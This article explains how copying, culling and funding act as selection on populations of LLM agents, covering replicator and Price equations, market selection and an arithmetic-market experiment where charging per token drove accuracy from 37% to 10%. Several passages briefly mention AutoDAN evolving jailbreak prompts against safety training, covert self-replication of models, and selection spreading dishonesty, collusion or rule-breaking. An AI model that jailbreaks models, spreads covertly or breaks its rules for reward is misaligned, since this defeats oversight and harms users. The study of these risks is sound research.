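# Resource allocation and replication as selection mechanisms in populations of AI agents

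## What selection among AI agents requires

Selection among AI agents is a change in the make-up of a population of agents that happens because some agents are copied, kept or funded more than others, either by people or under the rules of a market. An agent here is an AI system that acts over several steps. It usually consists of a large language model, the instructions it runs under (its system prompt), a memory, a set of tools and a budget. Suppose a firm has twenty agents that check invoices. They use the same underlying model and differ only in their system prompts. Each earns a fee for every invoice it handles and pays for the computing time it uses. At the end of each week, the firm shuts down any agent whose balance has fallen below zero. To replace it, the firm picks one of the most profitable agents, has a language model revise that agent's prompt, and starts a new agent with the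 revised prompt. After half a year, the firm's twenty agents may handle invoices quite differently from the first twenty, although no single agent ever changed the way it worked.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran a laboratory version of this with arithmetic problems instead of invoices. Their agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rule, so agents acting strategically cannot explain what happened to the population.

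### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). Different kinds of individuals survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heritable fitness). While all three principles hold, the population changes.

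The heredity condition needs a small correction, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). The trait has to be heritable, but fitness itself need not be. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is inherited, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproduction. Lewontin himself had reworded the condition in terms of traits by 1980. For AI agents, the question is therefore whether a copy resembles its parent in a particular trait, such as accuracy, the amount of text it produces, or its willingness to cooperate.

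Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he counted cultural as well as genetic inheritance. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster. The same would happen to two kinds of agent at a firm with ample money if it copied one kind weekly and the other monthly. It also does not matter that people do the choosing, since on Godfrey-Smith's account the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology.

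Almost any part of an AI agent can pass to the next one.

| Inherited part | How it passes on | Where changes come from |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Someone copies a text | A person or a language model rewrites it |
| Model weights (the numbers that training sets) | Someone copies a file | Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, or merging the weights of two models |
| Memory | The new agent starts with the old one's notes and records | Whatever each agent adds while it works |
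| Tools | The new agent receives the same software and access rights | Someone adds, removes or replaces a tool |
| Agent code (the program that calls the model and acts on its output) | Someone copies the program | A programmer or a coding model edits it |

According to Godfrey-Smith, heredity requires only that parents and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. A rewritten prompt may share hardly a sentence with its parent and still inherit a trait from it, such as making the agent double-check sums, provided that most unrelated prompts in the population lack that trait.

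Exact heredity, however, can stop evolution. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways a language model could reproduce. The method that takes the fewest resources, copying the weight file, produces perfect copies and no new variation, so a lineage (one founder and all its descendants) multiplies without evolving. If two different weight files are copied at different rates, their proportions still change, but only until one has crowded out the other.

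To get variation, Hintze had very small models write a "genome", a program that trains an offspring model to write the same program. Errors in the text served as mutations. In the simplest version, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and the errors in the rest all broke the program. Hintze then added comment lines, which the computer ignores, and a harmless error appeared in one of them. All 20 of that mutant's offspring inherited the error, as did all 20 offspring of one of those offspring.

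Changes to a working agent are usually less blind than this. An engineer who edits a prompt is trying to improve it, and a language model asked to rewrite one tends to change it in particular ways. Godfrey-Smith allows that Darwinian evolution can run on variation that has a direction, though selection then explains less of the result. Pilgrim and colleagues measured how much less, using a neutral condition in which the same model rewrote the prompts but agents were removed and copied at random.

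The remaining requirement is that agents survive and are copied at different rates, which budgets, benchmarks and users can all bring about. For example, a developer keeps the configuration with the highest test score, or a subscriber cancels one assistant and pays for another. A limited computing budget is enough on its own. In one of Hintze's experiments, each of 100 models received 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation. A model's own training used part of this budget, and each offspring took another 1 trillion operations. The founding model used 15.6 trillion for training, which left enough for 24 offspring. Although nobody scored the models, those that used less computation for training and copied themselves accurately left more working descendants. Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent.

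An agent has an advantage of this kind only under a particular rule. Lewontin recounted test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues, who let molecules of RNA copy themselves in a solution. With an inhibitor in the mixture, the ordinary molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Similarly, a terse prompt is an advantage only where somebody charges by the word.

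Many real choices among agents involve no copying. If a firm has ten careful agents and ten careless ones doing a job and shuts down five of the careless ones, the careful share rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Godfrey-Smith calls this culling, and he largely agrees with those who see it as part of evolution by natural selection but not enough on its own. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* takes the opposite view and supports it with simulations. It argues that if evolution means change in the distribution of variation that results from interactions affecting fitness, then a population can evolve even if nothing in it reproduces.

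The practical difference between the two cases matters more than the choice of definition. Culling agents, or moving money from one to another, only shifts weight among existing agents, so the firm will never get an agent more careful than the most careful of the original twenty. Copying with variation may produce a more careful agent, whose descendants may be more careful still.

### Learning, training and drift

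A population of agents can also change because its members learn. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of systems built from many language-model agents, write the basic step as an update of memory:

m(t+1) = ψ(m(t), h(t))

Here m(t) is the agent's memory at step t, h(t) is what it has just observed, done and got back, and ψ is the rule that updates the memory with this new experience. This update doesn't require any agent to disappear.

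An agent that loses a contract and rewrites its own system prompt before the next bid is learning. The change resembles selection, because a loss triggered it and prompts are what lineages inherit, but there is still one agent afterwards, and no other agent has gained a larger share of the population from the rewriting. Pilgrim and colleagues make this distinction when they contrast their own market with a bidding arena by Ying and colleagues, whose agents reflect on their results and rewrite their own instructions. If the agent instead drafts five new prompts, tries each of them and keeps the one that earns most, the prompts form a population inside the agent, and there is selection among them.

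*Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a system that mixes selection and learning among agents that hold wealth. The system periodically creates new agents by mutating the prompts of rich ones, which is plain selection. But it typically replaces a bankrupt agent by amending that agent's own prompt, either to correct what went wrong or to try something complementary. A failed agent therefore leaves a descendant that is deliberately different from it. Godfrey-Smith notes that a population can respond to selection whenever offspring relate systematically to their parents, even by being unlike them, though such cases hardly look Darwinian to someone who wants to explain how adaptations build up. "Learning" seems a better word than "selection" for this kind of replacement.

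Gradient training, which produces language models, adjusts the weights of one model in many small steps, each meant to reduce its error on a batch of examples. The model has no rivals that could grow at its expense, so training is not selection among agents, even though people often say that it "selects" for some behaviour. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, formally separates the two processes. One group of theorems concerns what a single model must keep distinct to predict text as well as possible. A separate extension concerns competition among model lineages and holds only under added assumptions of heredity, variation and selection.

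In practice, training is often nested within selection. For example, a laboratory might fine-tune eight copies of a model on different data and release the one with the best test score. Each copy is trained in its own run, and the laboratory then selects among the results. If it also starts the next eight runs from the selected copy's weights, the successive models form a lineage.

Drift is change in a population's make-up that comes from chance rather than from any advantage. It is hardest to recognise when luck looks like skill. If twenty trading agents with no skill guess every day whether a price will rise, each has a 1/32 chance of being right five days in a row, and the chance that at least one of them manages it is 1 − (31/32)^20, or about 47 per cent. A firm that copies this agent's prompt across the whole population changes the population's make-up completely and spreads every odd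 habit in the prompt, without gaining any skill. Godfrey-Smith describes the general case, in which a heritable trait becomes more common because its bearers happened to leave more offspring, although the trait did nothing to help them.

One cannot tell from a single run whether a prompt spread through luck or selection. Repeating the run helps, because a real advantage should favour the same sort of prompt each time, while luck will favour different ones.

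Drift and selection can act on the same passage of text. One of Hintze's lineages carried a short story in its genome, which the program copied but never used. Through drift, the story lost its title and some of its words over 300 steps, and its meaning moved steadily away from the original. Two deletions also shortened it from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. Selection may well have contributed to this shortening, because Hintze was selecting for copying that used fewer resources, and a shorter genome takes fewer resources to copy.

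### What competes with what

Twenty agents running on the same base model share the same weights, but their prompts compete. Whether a given change counts as selection therefore depends on which things are treated as the competing individuals, a problem that biologists and philosophers have debated for decades as the "units of selection". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* separates questions that are often confused in this debate. Two of these questions concern replicators, which pass on copies of themselves, and interactors, which meet the environment as wholes and do well or badly there. In the invoice firm, the interactor is the whole agent, with its model, tools and budget, since that is what makes a profit or a loss, while the replicator is the prompt, the only part passed on to the next agent.

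The language model's role also varies. Hintze observes that in searches that evolve programs or the code of agents, the model supplies the mutations but does not reproduce.

Selection at one level may oppose selection at another. In Lewontin's example, a mutant particle inside a fungus's cells displaces the normal one, but a fungus with only mutant particles dies. Similarly, prompts that produce long, billable sessions might displace thriftier ones within one vendor's product, while customers annoyed by the bills leave for another vendor. Prompts would then be competing within the vendor, and model lineages (successive versions, each built from the one before) would be competing between vendors. A count of prompts within the first vendor would show the long-session prompts spreading but would miss the loss of customers.

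The level at which selection acts also limits what it can achieve. Dalla Riva proves that a model's frozen weights limit which situations it can tell apart, and that no prompt can extend this limit. If a base model responds identically to a genuine invoice and a certain kind of forgery under every prompt, selecting among prompts will never yield an agent that catches the forgery. Fine-tuning the model or replacing it might. A new tool that brings in other evidence about the invoice might also work, but the theorem does not cover that case.

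### Where such selection happens today

Engineers sometimes set up selection on purpose. Pilgrim and colleagues list several tools that do this, including PromptBreeder and EvoPrompt, which evolve prompts to score higher on a chosen task, and AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to evolve prompts that defeat a model's safety training. In each tool, someone has specified the criterion for success in advance.

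In a far more ordinary case, a developer tries several prompts, or several versions of the software around a model, drops those that do badly and copies those that work. Pilgrim and colleagues liken their design to this practice. The developer may not keep a written score or think of the process as evolution.

Users contribute to selection by switching assistants. This moves money and attention between existing products, so by itself it is more like culling than breeding. Copying happens when a developer retires the less popular product and builds the next version from the popular one, or when a competitor imitates the popular one.

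Agents that pay their own costs need the least supervision. In *Economy of Minds*, an agent loses wealth through unhelpful actions or long inactivity, and the system deletes it when its wealth turns negative. People wrote these rules but do not judge each agent. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) adopts the terms "breeder" for settings that people control and "ecosystem" for open ones. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) shows that there is disagreement about how close AI has come to a dangerous form of the open kind. Hintze's results illustrate the present obstacles. It remains technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring, and the computing required would make the covert spread of a current model easy to detect.

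The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, counts selection pressures among seven risk factors in its 2025 report on multi-agent risks. The others include network effects and destabilising dynamics, and the harm the report has in view is that groups of agents fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. It compares gradient training to the development of one organism. The choices of developers, consumers and regulators, who use, copy or ban particular models, it compares to the forces that govern survival and reproduction. (It is not strict about the term, since it also calls gradient training the most salient selection pressure in the making of today's most powerful systems.)

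The concern is that dispositions such as dishonesty or spite might spread where an agent's success depends on doing better than the others, and that agents may acquire capabilities by repeatedly exploiting one another's weaknesses. The report distinguishes selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist where nothing adapts. Twenty agents may compete hard for the same invoices all year, but if none of them learns and the firm never shuts one down, copies one or changes a budget, the population will not change.

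## How copying and funding change the mix of agents

When a firm copies some of its agents more often than others, a short calculation gives the new mix. Suppose the population has N agents, and a share q(i) of them belongs to type i (all the agents with a particular prompt, say). Each agent of that type leaves w(i) agents in the next round on average, counting itself if it survives. This number is the type's fitness. The next round then contains N × q(i) × w(i) agents of type i. The population as a whole has grown by a factor W, the average of all the fitnesses weighted by the types' shares. Dividing the first number by the new total gives the type's new share:

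q′(i) = q(i) × w(i) / W

This is the discrete replicator equation. N cancels, so a type gains share when its fitness is above the mean and loses share when it is below. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) traces the best-known version, which is in continuous time, to Taylor and Jonker in 1978.

Take three prompts that start with equal shares and whose numbers grow by 10, 5 and 0 per cent a round.

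| Round | Share of the 10% prompt | Share of the 5% prompt | Share of the 0% prompt | Mean growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 49.7% | 31.2% | 19.1% | 6.5% |
| 25 | 71.2% | 22.2% | 6.6% | 8.2% |
| 50 | 90.4% | 8.8% | 0.8% | 9.5% |

The middle prompt holds its share in the first round, because it grows exactly as fast as the average. After that the average rises and the prompt falls behind. If nothing limits the population's size, the number of agents running this prompt grows more than elevenfold over 50 rounds, but its share drops by almost three quarters. In a population held at twenty, the number running it would fall from about seven to about two.

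The ratio between two types changes by the same factor every round, here 1.10/1.05 for the two faster prompts, so the logarithm of the ratio rises in a straight line. In continuous time, the logarithm of a type's share changes at a rate equal to its excess fitness, which is its fitness minus the mean (*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, 2026). All this assumes that the growth rates are constant. If they depend on which other agents are present, the equation still holds, but with new values of w each round.

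### Money, evidence and weights

Money that agents reinvest follows the same equation. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) analyse a market in which each round ends in one of several outcomes. Before each round, every agent divides all its money among claims that each pay out only if a particular outcome occurs. With total wealth set to 1, the price of a claim equals the average fraction of wealth that agents stake on it, weighted by their wealth. When an outcome occurs, each agent's wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the fraction it staked on that outcome to the claim's price. The fraction staked is therefore the agent's fitness, and the price is the mean fitness.

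Suppose two agents with equal wealth bet on two possible outcomes, A and B. One stakes 80 per cent of its money on A, the other stakes 50 per cent on A, and each stakes the rest on B, so the price of the claim on A is 0.65. If A occurs, the first agent's share of all wealth rises to 0.5 × 0.8/0.65, or 61.5 per cent. If B occurs, it falls to 28.6 per cent.

Bayesian updating gives the same numbers. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two hypotheses, and the probability of A is 80 per cent under the first and 50 per cent under the second. After observing A, they should raise their credence in the first to 61.5 per cent. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) sets the two formulas side by side. The prior probability takes the place of the old share, and the likelihood (the probability of the observation under a hypothesis) takes the place of fitness. *Dynamics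 of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) describes Bayesian updating as natural selection without variation in a fluctuating environment. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) treats Bayesian updating as a special case of replicator dynamics, since the fitness of a type may depend on the whole population, whereas the likelihood of one hypothesis does not depend on how much anyone believes the others.

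Computer scientists arrived at nearly the same rule in the multiplicative-weights algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose quality is unknown. It keeps a weight for each option. After each round, it multiplies each weight by exp(η × payoff), where η is a learning rate, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) obtains the discrete replicator rule by replacing the exponential with its linear approximation, 1 + η × payoff. With payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 and η = 0.01, the linear version multiplies the weights by 1.10, 1.05 and 1, as in the table above, and the exponential version multiplies them by 1.105, 1.051 and 1. A company that uses such an algorithm to divide tasks among its agents therefore selects among them.

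Selection can look just like learning to someone who sees only a population's average behaviour. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) consider lineages of agents that choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct, for example between sending a document and withholding it. Each lineage has a fixed tendency: in one, 30 per cent of the copies send the document, in another 90 per cent. Each round rewards one of the two actions, and only the copies that took it reproduce. If the lineages' tendencies are at first spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, then after n rounds, of which k rewarded sending, the population's average tendency to send is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If eight of ten rounds rewarded sending, the average is 75 per cent. A single agent that began with no opinion and counted its past rewards would arrive at the same figure.

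### Where copying and funding differ

The shared equation tracks agents' shares but not what each share consists of. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) reports that the population geneticist George Price held that selection is distinct from reproduction and heredity and can also act on inanimate objects. Giving an agent a larger budget is selection without reproduction, and in practice it works quite differently from copying.

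Suppose a prompt has come to account for half of a firm's spending. If the firm copied the prompt, ten agents may now be running it, each building up different memories, and if one fails the others carry on. If the firm instead increased the prompt's funding, a single agent may control all of that money, and one corrupted memory puts all of it at risk. The firm can take the money back next week, but it has to find and shut down copies one by one, which is harder if customers have their own. Only copying can add new variants. Neither process can revive a type that has disappeared, because a share of zero multiplied by any fitness is still zero.

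*Economy of Minds* uses both funding and copying but keeps them separate. Its agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it and collects any reward that follows, so money flows back to agents whose work made later steps worth paying for. Wealth does not help an agent win, because the system fixes each agent's bid when the agent joins. Wealth matters between tasks, when all agents may have to pay rent and their balances determine which of them survive and become parents. A new agent starts with a standard sum, however rich its parent was.

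Newcomers could wait forever behind established agents with high bids, so the system sets a newcomer's bid slightly above the highest competing bid the first time the newcomer is eligible to act. This guarantees it one trial. During final testing, the system switches off payments, rent and births, so past wealth affects the results only through its earlier effect on which agents survived and reproduced.

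### The Price equation

The replicator equation follows types. Often a firm would rather follow a trait, such as average accuracy, in a population where copies differ somewhat from their parents. Price's equation does this by splitting the change in the trait's average into two parts:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × Δz)/W

Here z is an agent's value for the trait, w is its fitness, and W is the mean fitness. The covariance term, Cov(w, z), is the effect of selection. It equals the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, and it is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. In the transmission term, E(w × Δz), Δz is the difference in trait value between a parent and the average of its copies. The term averages this difference over all parents, weighted by how many copies each one left.

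Suppose that two of four agents double-check their sums (z = 1) and two do not (z = 0). Those that double-check leave three copies each (w = 3) and the others leave one each (w = 1), so mean fitness is 2. The average of w × z is 6/4 = 1.5, and the product of the averages is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The covariance is therefore 0.5, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 2 gives a rise of 0.25, or 25 percentage points. If the copies are faithful, the transmission term is zero and the share of agents with the trait goes from 50 to 75 per cent. Counting the new agents gives the same result, since six of the eight double-check.

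If the model that rewrites the prompts drops the instruction to double-check in one copy out of three, Δz is −1/3 for each careful parent and w × Δz is −1. Averaged over all four parents, this is −0.5, and dividing by 2 gives a loss of 25 points. The trait stays at 50 per cent even though the agents that have it leave three times as many copies. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) notes that selection and transmission often oppose each other, as they do here.

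Selection and rewriting can also change a population in the same direction. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed and copied agents at random, average accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent over 25 rounds, apparently because the model that rewrote the prompts tended to make them more elaborate. With ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant. In the market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. Comparing the two rises suggests that rewriting alone could account for about half of the market's gain. This estimate is probably too high, because the random condition replaced two agents a round and the market only 0.74, so the random condition involved more rewriting.

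Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that the equation counts shares in the new population by ancestry. In the example with faulty copying, 75 per cent of the new agents descend from careful parents, but only 50 per cent are careful. A firm that uses the equation must therefore record each new agent's parent. The transmission term also includes every change that the covariance leaves out, such as learning by existing agents that rewrite their own prompts between rounds.

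Some biologists consider the equation empty. Frank quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who call it the equivalent of a tautology, and van Veelen and colleagues, who liken it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one goal more than the opponent. Frank agrees that it is an identity, true of any two populations whose members can be matched as ancestors and descendants, and that it cannot predict many rounds ahead without further assumptions. He values it for separating the effect of who was copied from the effect of what happened in copying. Someone with a log of past agents can use it to measure how much each contributed to an observed change. It doesn't show why the careful agents left more copies. They may have been lucky, or some other trait they shared may have earned the money.

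### Rules for choosing whom to copy

So far, fitness has been a given number. In practice, a rule turns scores or earnings into copies, and the same difference in performance can have very different effects under different rules. Suppose each agent in half of a large population earns 0.6 a round, and each agent in the other half earns 0.5.

| Rule | What happens each round | Higher earners after one round |
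|---|---|---|
| Proportional copying | Agents leave copies in proportion to earnings | 54.5% |
| Keeping the top half | The lower half disappears and the upper half supplies the replacements | 100% |
| Tournament of two | For each new place, two agents are drawn at random and the better one is copied | 75% |
| Bankruptcy | Agents whose balance falls below zero are replaced | 50% if both types cover their costs |
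| Imitation, β = 1 | Each agent meets a random peer and may copy it | 51.2% |
| Imitation, β = 10 | As above, but more sensitive to earnings | 61.6% |

Keeping the top half and holding tournaments both use only the order of the scores, so an agent gains as much from a narrow win as from a large one. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on cooperation in which Vallinder and Hughes used the top-half rule. In each of ten generations, the better half survived and gave advice to the new agents. The top-half rule works fast, but when scores are noisy it also removes agents through bad luck. If twenty agents differ only in luck, it still discards ten of them every round. Larger tournaments are faster and harsher than small ones. With five entrants instead of two, the higher earners would go from 50 to about 97 per cent of the population in one round.

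Bankruptcy works as a threshold. In the accuracy market of Pilgrim and colleagues, agents started with 1,000 units and received 100 for each answer, but paid a fine of 500 if it was wrong. An agent therefore broke even at 80 per cent accuracy and was fairly safe above that level. In their other market, agents paid one unit for every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) they produced, so they broke even at 100 tokens an answer. The first agents averaged 309, which would bankrupt a typical one in its fifth round. The average fell to 160 by the end, still too many to cover costs, and about two agents went bankrupt per round throughout the experiment. Profit also had a limited effect on the choice of parents, since each replacement descended from one of the five most profitable survivors, picked with equal chances.

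Imitation needs no central authority. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use it to model 512 people who each run an AI assistant and compare notes with one another. A user can copy a peer's choice of model and general instruction (to act selfishly or for the group), but not the detailed strategy, which people usually cannot see even in their own assistant. The chance of copying follows the Fermi rule:

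probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (peer's payoff − own payoff)))

The parameter β sets the intensity of selection. At β = 0, a user has a 50 per cent chance of copying a peer, whatever their payoffs. As β grows, users almost always copy a peer with a higher payoff and almost never copy one with a lower payoff, and imitation gives the same result as a tournament of two. Willis and colleagues set β to 1 and call this moderate selection, but it is fairly weak because their payoffs run from 0 to 1. A user with the lowest possible payoff copies a peer with the highest with a probability of only 73 per cent, and the probability in the reverse case is 27 per cent. This matters little for their purpose, because they wanted to know which mixtures of users the population moves towards and make no claim about how long it would take.

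### When all copies share the same luck

Fitness usually varies from round to round, and its arithmetic mean can overstate long-run growth. Suppose a trading agent has an equal chance each round of doubling its money or losing 60 per cent of it. The mean factor is (2 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2, which suggests growth of 20 per cent a round. But one good round and one bad round together multiply the money by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so over a long run the agent loses about 11 per cent a round (√0.8 ≈ 0.894). After 100 rounds, only about one such agent in ten has more than it started with. The mean stays high because a few agents have been extremely lucky.

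The same reasoning applies to a lineage of a thousand copies if they all make the same trade. When each copy trades in its own market, good and bad results average out every round, and the lineage grows by about 20 per cent. If all the copies hold the same position in the same market, the whole lineage doubles or shrinks together, and a competitor whose size stays constant will overtake it in the long run. A lineage's long-run growth depends on the average of the logarithm of its growth factor.

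Brennan and colleagues work out what this implies for the choice between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. In their main example, 80 per cent of rounds reward completing the task and 20 per cent reward good conduct. All copies face the same kind of round, and those that took the wrong action leave no descendants. An individual copy does best by always completing the task. A lineage in which every copy does so dies out the first time conduct is rewarded, after five rounds on average. If a share f of the copies completes the task and each successful copy leaves m descendants, the long-run growth rate is

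log m + 0.8 × log f + 0.2 × log(1 − f)

which is highest at f = 0.8. In the fastest-growing lineage, then, the copies divide in the same proportions as the rewards, although each copy is rewarded only 68 per cent of the time. A lineage with f = 0.9 falls behind this one by about 4 per cent a round, and one with f = 0.5 by about 18 per cent.

The best f depends heavily on how much of the risk the copies share. If each copy faces its own separate draw in half of the rounds, the best f rises to 0.88. If the draws are always separate, it is 1, and always completing the task is best for the lineage too. Brennan and colleagues give a platform's policy, applied to every copy at once, as an example of shared risk, and the independent judgements of different users as an example of separate risk. A milder penalty also changes the best f, which is 0.89 if copies that break the rule still leave a tenth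 of the usual number of descendants. The model is mathematical, and Brennan and colleagues leave open whether real language models would come to divide their actions in this way.

### Whether money flows to accurate agents

An investor who reinvests everything faces the same problem as such a lineage, with money in place of copies. If A occurs in 80 per cent of rounds, an agent's wealth grows fastest when it stakes 80 per cent on A and 20 per cent on B. This is the Kelly rule. It suggests that a market will gradually transfer wealth to whoever has the most accurate beliefs, which is the market selection hypothesis. Armen Alchian put forward an early version in 1950 and Milton Friedman another in 1953. On Friedman's account, a business that behaves as if it were maximising its returns prospers and can expand, even if its owners calculated nothing, while one that doesn't loses resources and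 survives only with outside help.

For agents with fixed stakes in the market described above, Easley and colleagues show exactly how fast the transfer happens. Let q(s) be the true probability of outcome s and α(s) the fraction an agent stakes on it. The agent's error is its relative entropy,

I(α) = sum over all s of q(s) × log(q(s)/α(s))

which is zero only if the stakes match the probabilities. In the long run, the logarithm of the ratio between two agents' wealth grows each round by the difference between their errors. An agent that splits its money evenly when A has a probability of 80 per cent has an error of 0.19, so an accurate competitor gains on it by about 21 per cent a round.

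The agents that predict most accurately do not always end up with the most wealth. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, recalls an earlier result by Lawrence Blume and David Easley that if all agents save at the same rate, those that maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with everything. If no agent follows that rule, the most accurate forecasters may lose out because they bet too much or too little. Sandroni then shows that accurate predictors do win when agents choose how much to save and discount the future at the same rate.

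Saving matters because money withdrawn from the market stops growing there. Suppose the owner of the accurate agent in the last example withdraws a quarter of its balance every round, while the evenly split agent keeps all its earnings. Each round, the accurate agent's wealth relative to its rival's is multiplied by 1.21 × 0.75, or about 0.91, so it falls even though the agent's predictions are perfect.

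Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, find that patience and beliefs alone determine who survives when the market allocates resources so well that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Complete markets, in which agents can trade claims on every possible outcome, meet this condition. Among equally patient agents, such a market favours Bayesian learners whose initial set of hypotheses includes the truth, and among these it favours those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate. In incomplete markets, agents' attitudes to gains and losses can also affect who survives. Most AI agents that earn money probably work in incomplete markets. An agent that checks invoices, for instance, can hardly buy insurance against a month of unusually difficult ones.

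Survival is harder for agents that are still learning. Many learning algorithms guarantee low "regret", which is the shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. Easley and colleagues prove that an agent survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. An algorithm whose regret grows only with the logarithm of time therefore loses its entire share of the wealth to a Bayesian whose finite list of hypotheses includes the true one. If every hypothesis on the list is even slightly wrong, the Bayesian loses everything to the algorithm instead. Small random errors in updating also ruin the Bayesian. The proofs assume a complete market, outcomes with constant probabilities and agents that ignore their own effect on prices.

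They also assume that the competition lasts long enough. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models an economy in which agents have finite lives and new ones keep arriving. Agents with more accurate beliefs die before their accuracy earns them much, and the richest at any moment are those whose bold bets have paid off. The same could easily happen in a firm that replaces its agents every few months.

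Selection can make the market as a whole less accurate even when it finds the most accurate agent. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that agents with opposite biases can correct one another, but this benefit disappears once a single agent holds all the wealth. Suppose the true probability of A is 80 per cent, and two equally rich agents stake 70 and 90 per cent of their wealth on it. The price of the claim on A starts at 0.80. The agent at 70 per cent has the smaller error, measured by relative entropy, so in the long run it takes all the money and the price settles at 0.70.

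## Selecting for one trait changes others

A firm that pays its agents a fixed fee per answer and charges them for every token selects for short answers. If agents need the extra text to get the answer right, the firm also selects for wrong answers. Accuracy is then a correlated trait, one that changes because it is linked to a trait under selection. Pilgrim and colleagues built their simulated market around this link between length and accuracy, which earlier research on language models had established.

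### The arithmetic market in full

In each round, all twenty agents received the same new arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking off, so any working had to appear in an agent's ordinary output. The twenty founding prompts were rewrites of a two-sentence original, which told the agent that it worked for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit a number through a tool. The same model wrote each later agent's prompt by rewriting the parent's prompt. Its instructions allowed it to change the structure, constraints or framing, and did not mention accuracy, cost or payment. A new agent inherited only the rewritten prompt.

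The market that fined wrong answers, the market that charged for tokens, and the neutral condition each had ten runs of 25 rounds, using the same ten sets of problems. The neutral condition removed and copied agents at random. The three conditions totaled 15,000 answers and 1,751 prompts.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left at the end | Final agents in the largest lineage |
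|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The token market penalised accuracy only indirectly, because accurate answers took more tokens. An agent that wrote 443 tokens per answer, the final average in the other market, would have lost 343 units a round and gone bankrupt in its third round. An agent that guessed in 50 tokens would have gained 50 units a round, regardless of how accurate its guesses were.

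Across all 1,751 agents, average token use and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.82. Within each of the three conditions, the correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.82. It was nearly as high in the condition without selection, so Pilgrim and colleagues attribute it to the language model itself. Models generally do better at this kind of arithmetic when they write out the steps.

The same pattern appears in the prompts. Late prompts in the accuracy market included "Work through each problem step by step" and "Double-check your calculations". Agents in the token market were given instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". None of the published fragments is an instruction to give wrong answers, so someone checking these prompts for bad conduct would probably have approved them.

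### Why the neutral condition is needed

Rewriting alone may make agents both wordier and more accurate, although neither increase in the neutral condition was statistically significant. Each market's final results should therefore be compared with those of the neutral condition. The accuracy market ended with higher accuracy (94 against 67 per cent), but its token use did not differ significantly (443 against 383). The token market ended with lower accuracy (10 against 67 per cent) and lower token use (160 against 383). Pilgrim and colleagues accordingly attribute three of the four changes to selection. The only correlated response the experiment demonstrates is that charging for tokens lowered accuracy. Fining errors may also have raised token use, but the rewriting could account for that rise.

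The comparison also makes the collapse in the token market look larger. Accuracy there fell 27 points from its starting level but ended 57 points below the neutral condition. Selection apparently had to overcome the rewriting model's tendency to raise accuracy.

Each run counts as a single observation in these tests because the agents within a run are related, and treating them as independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

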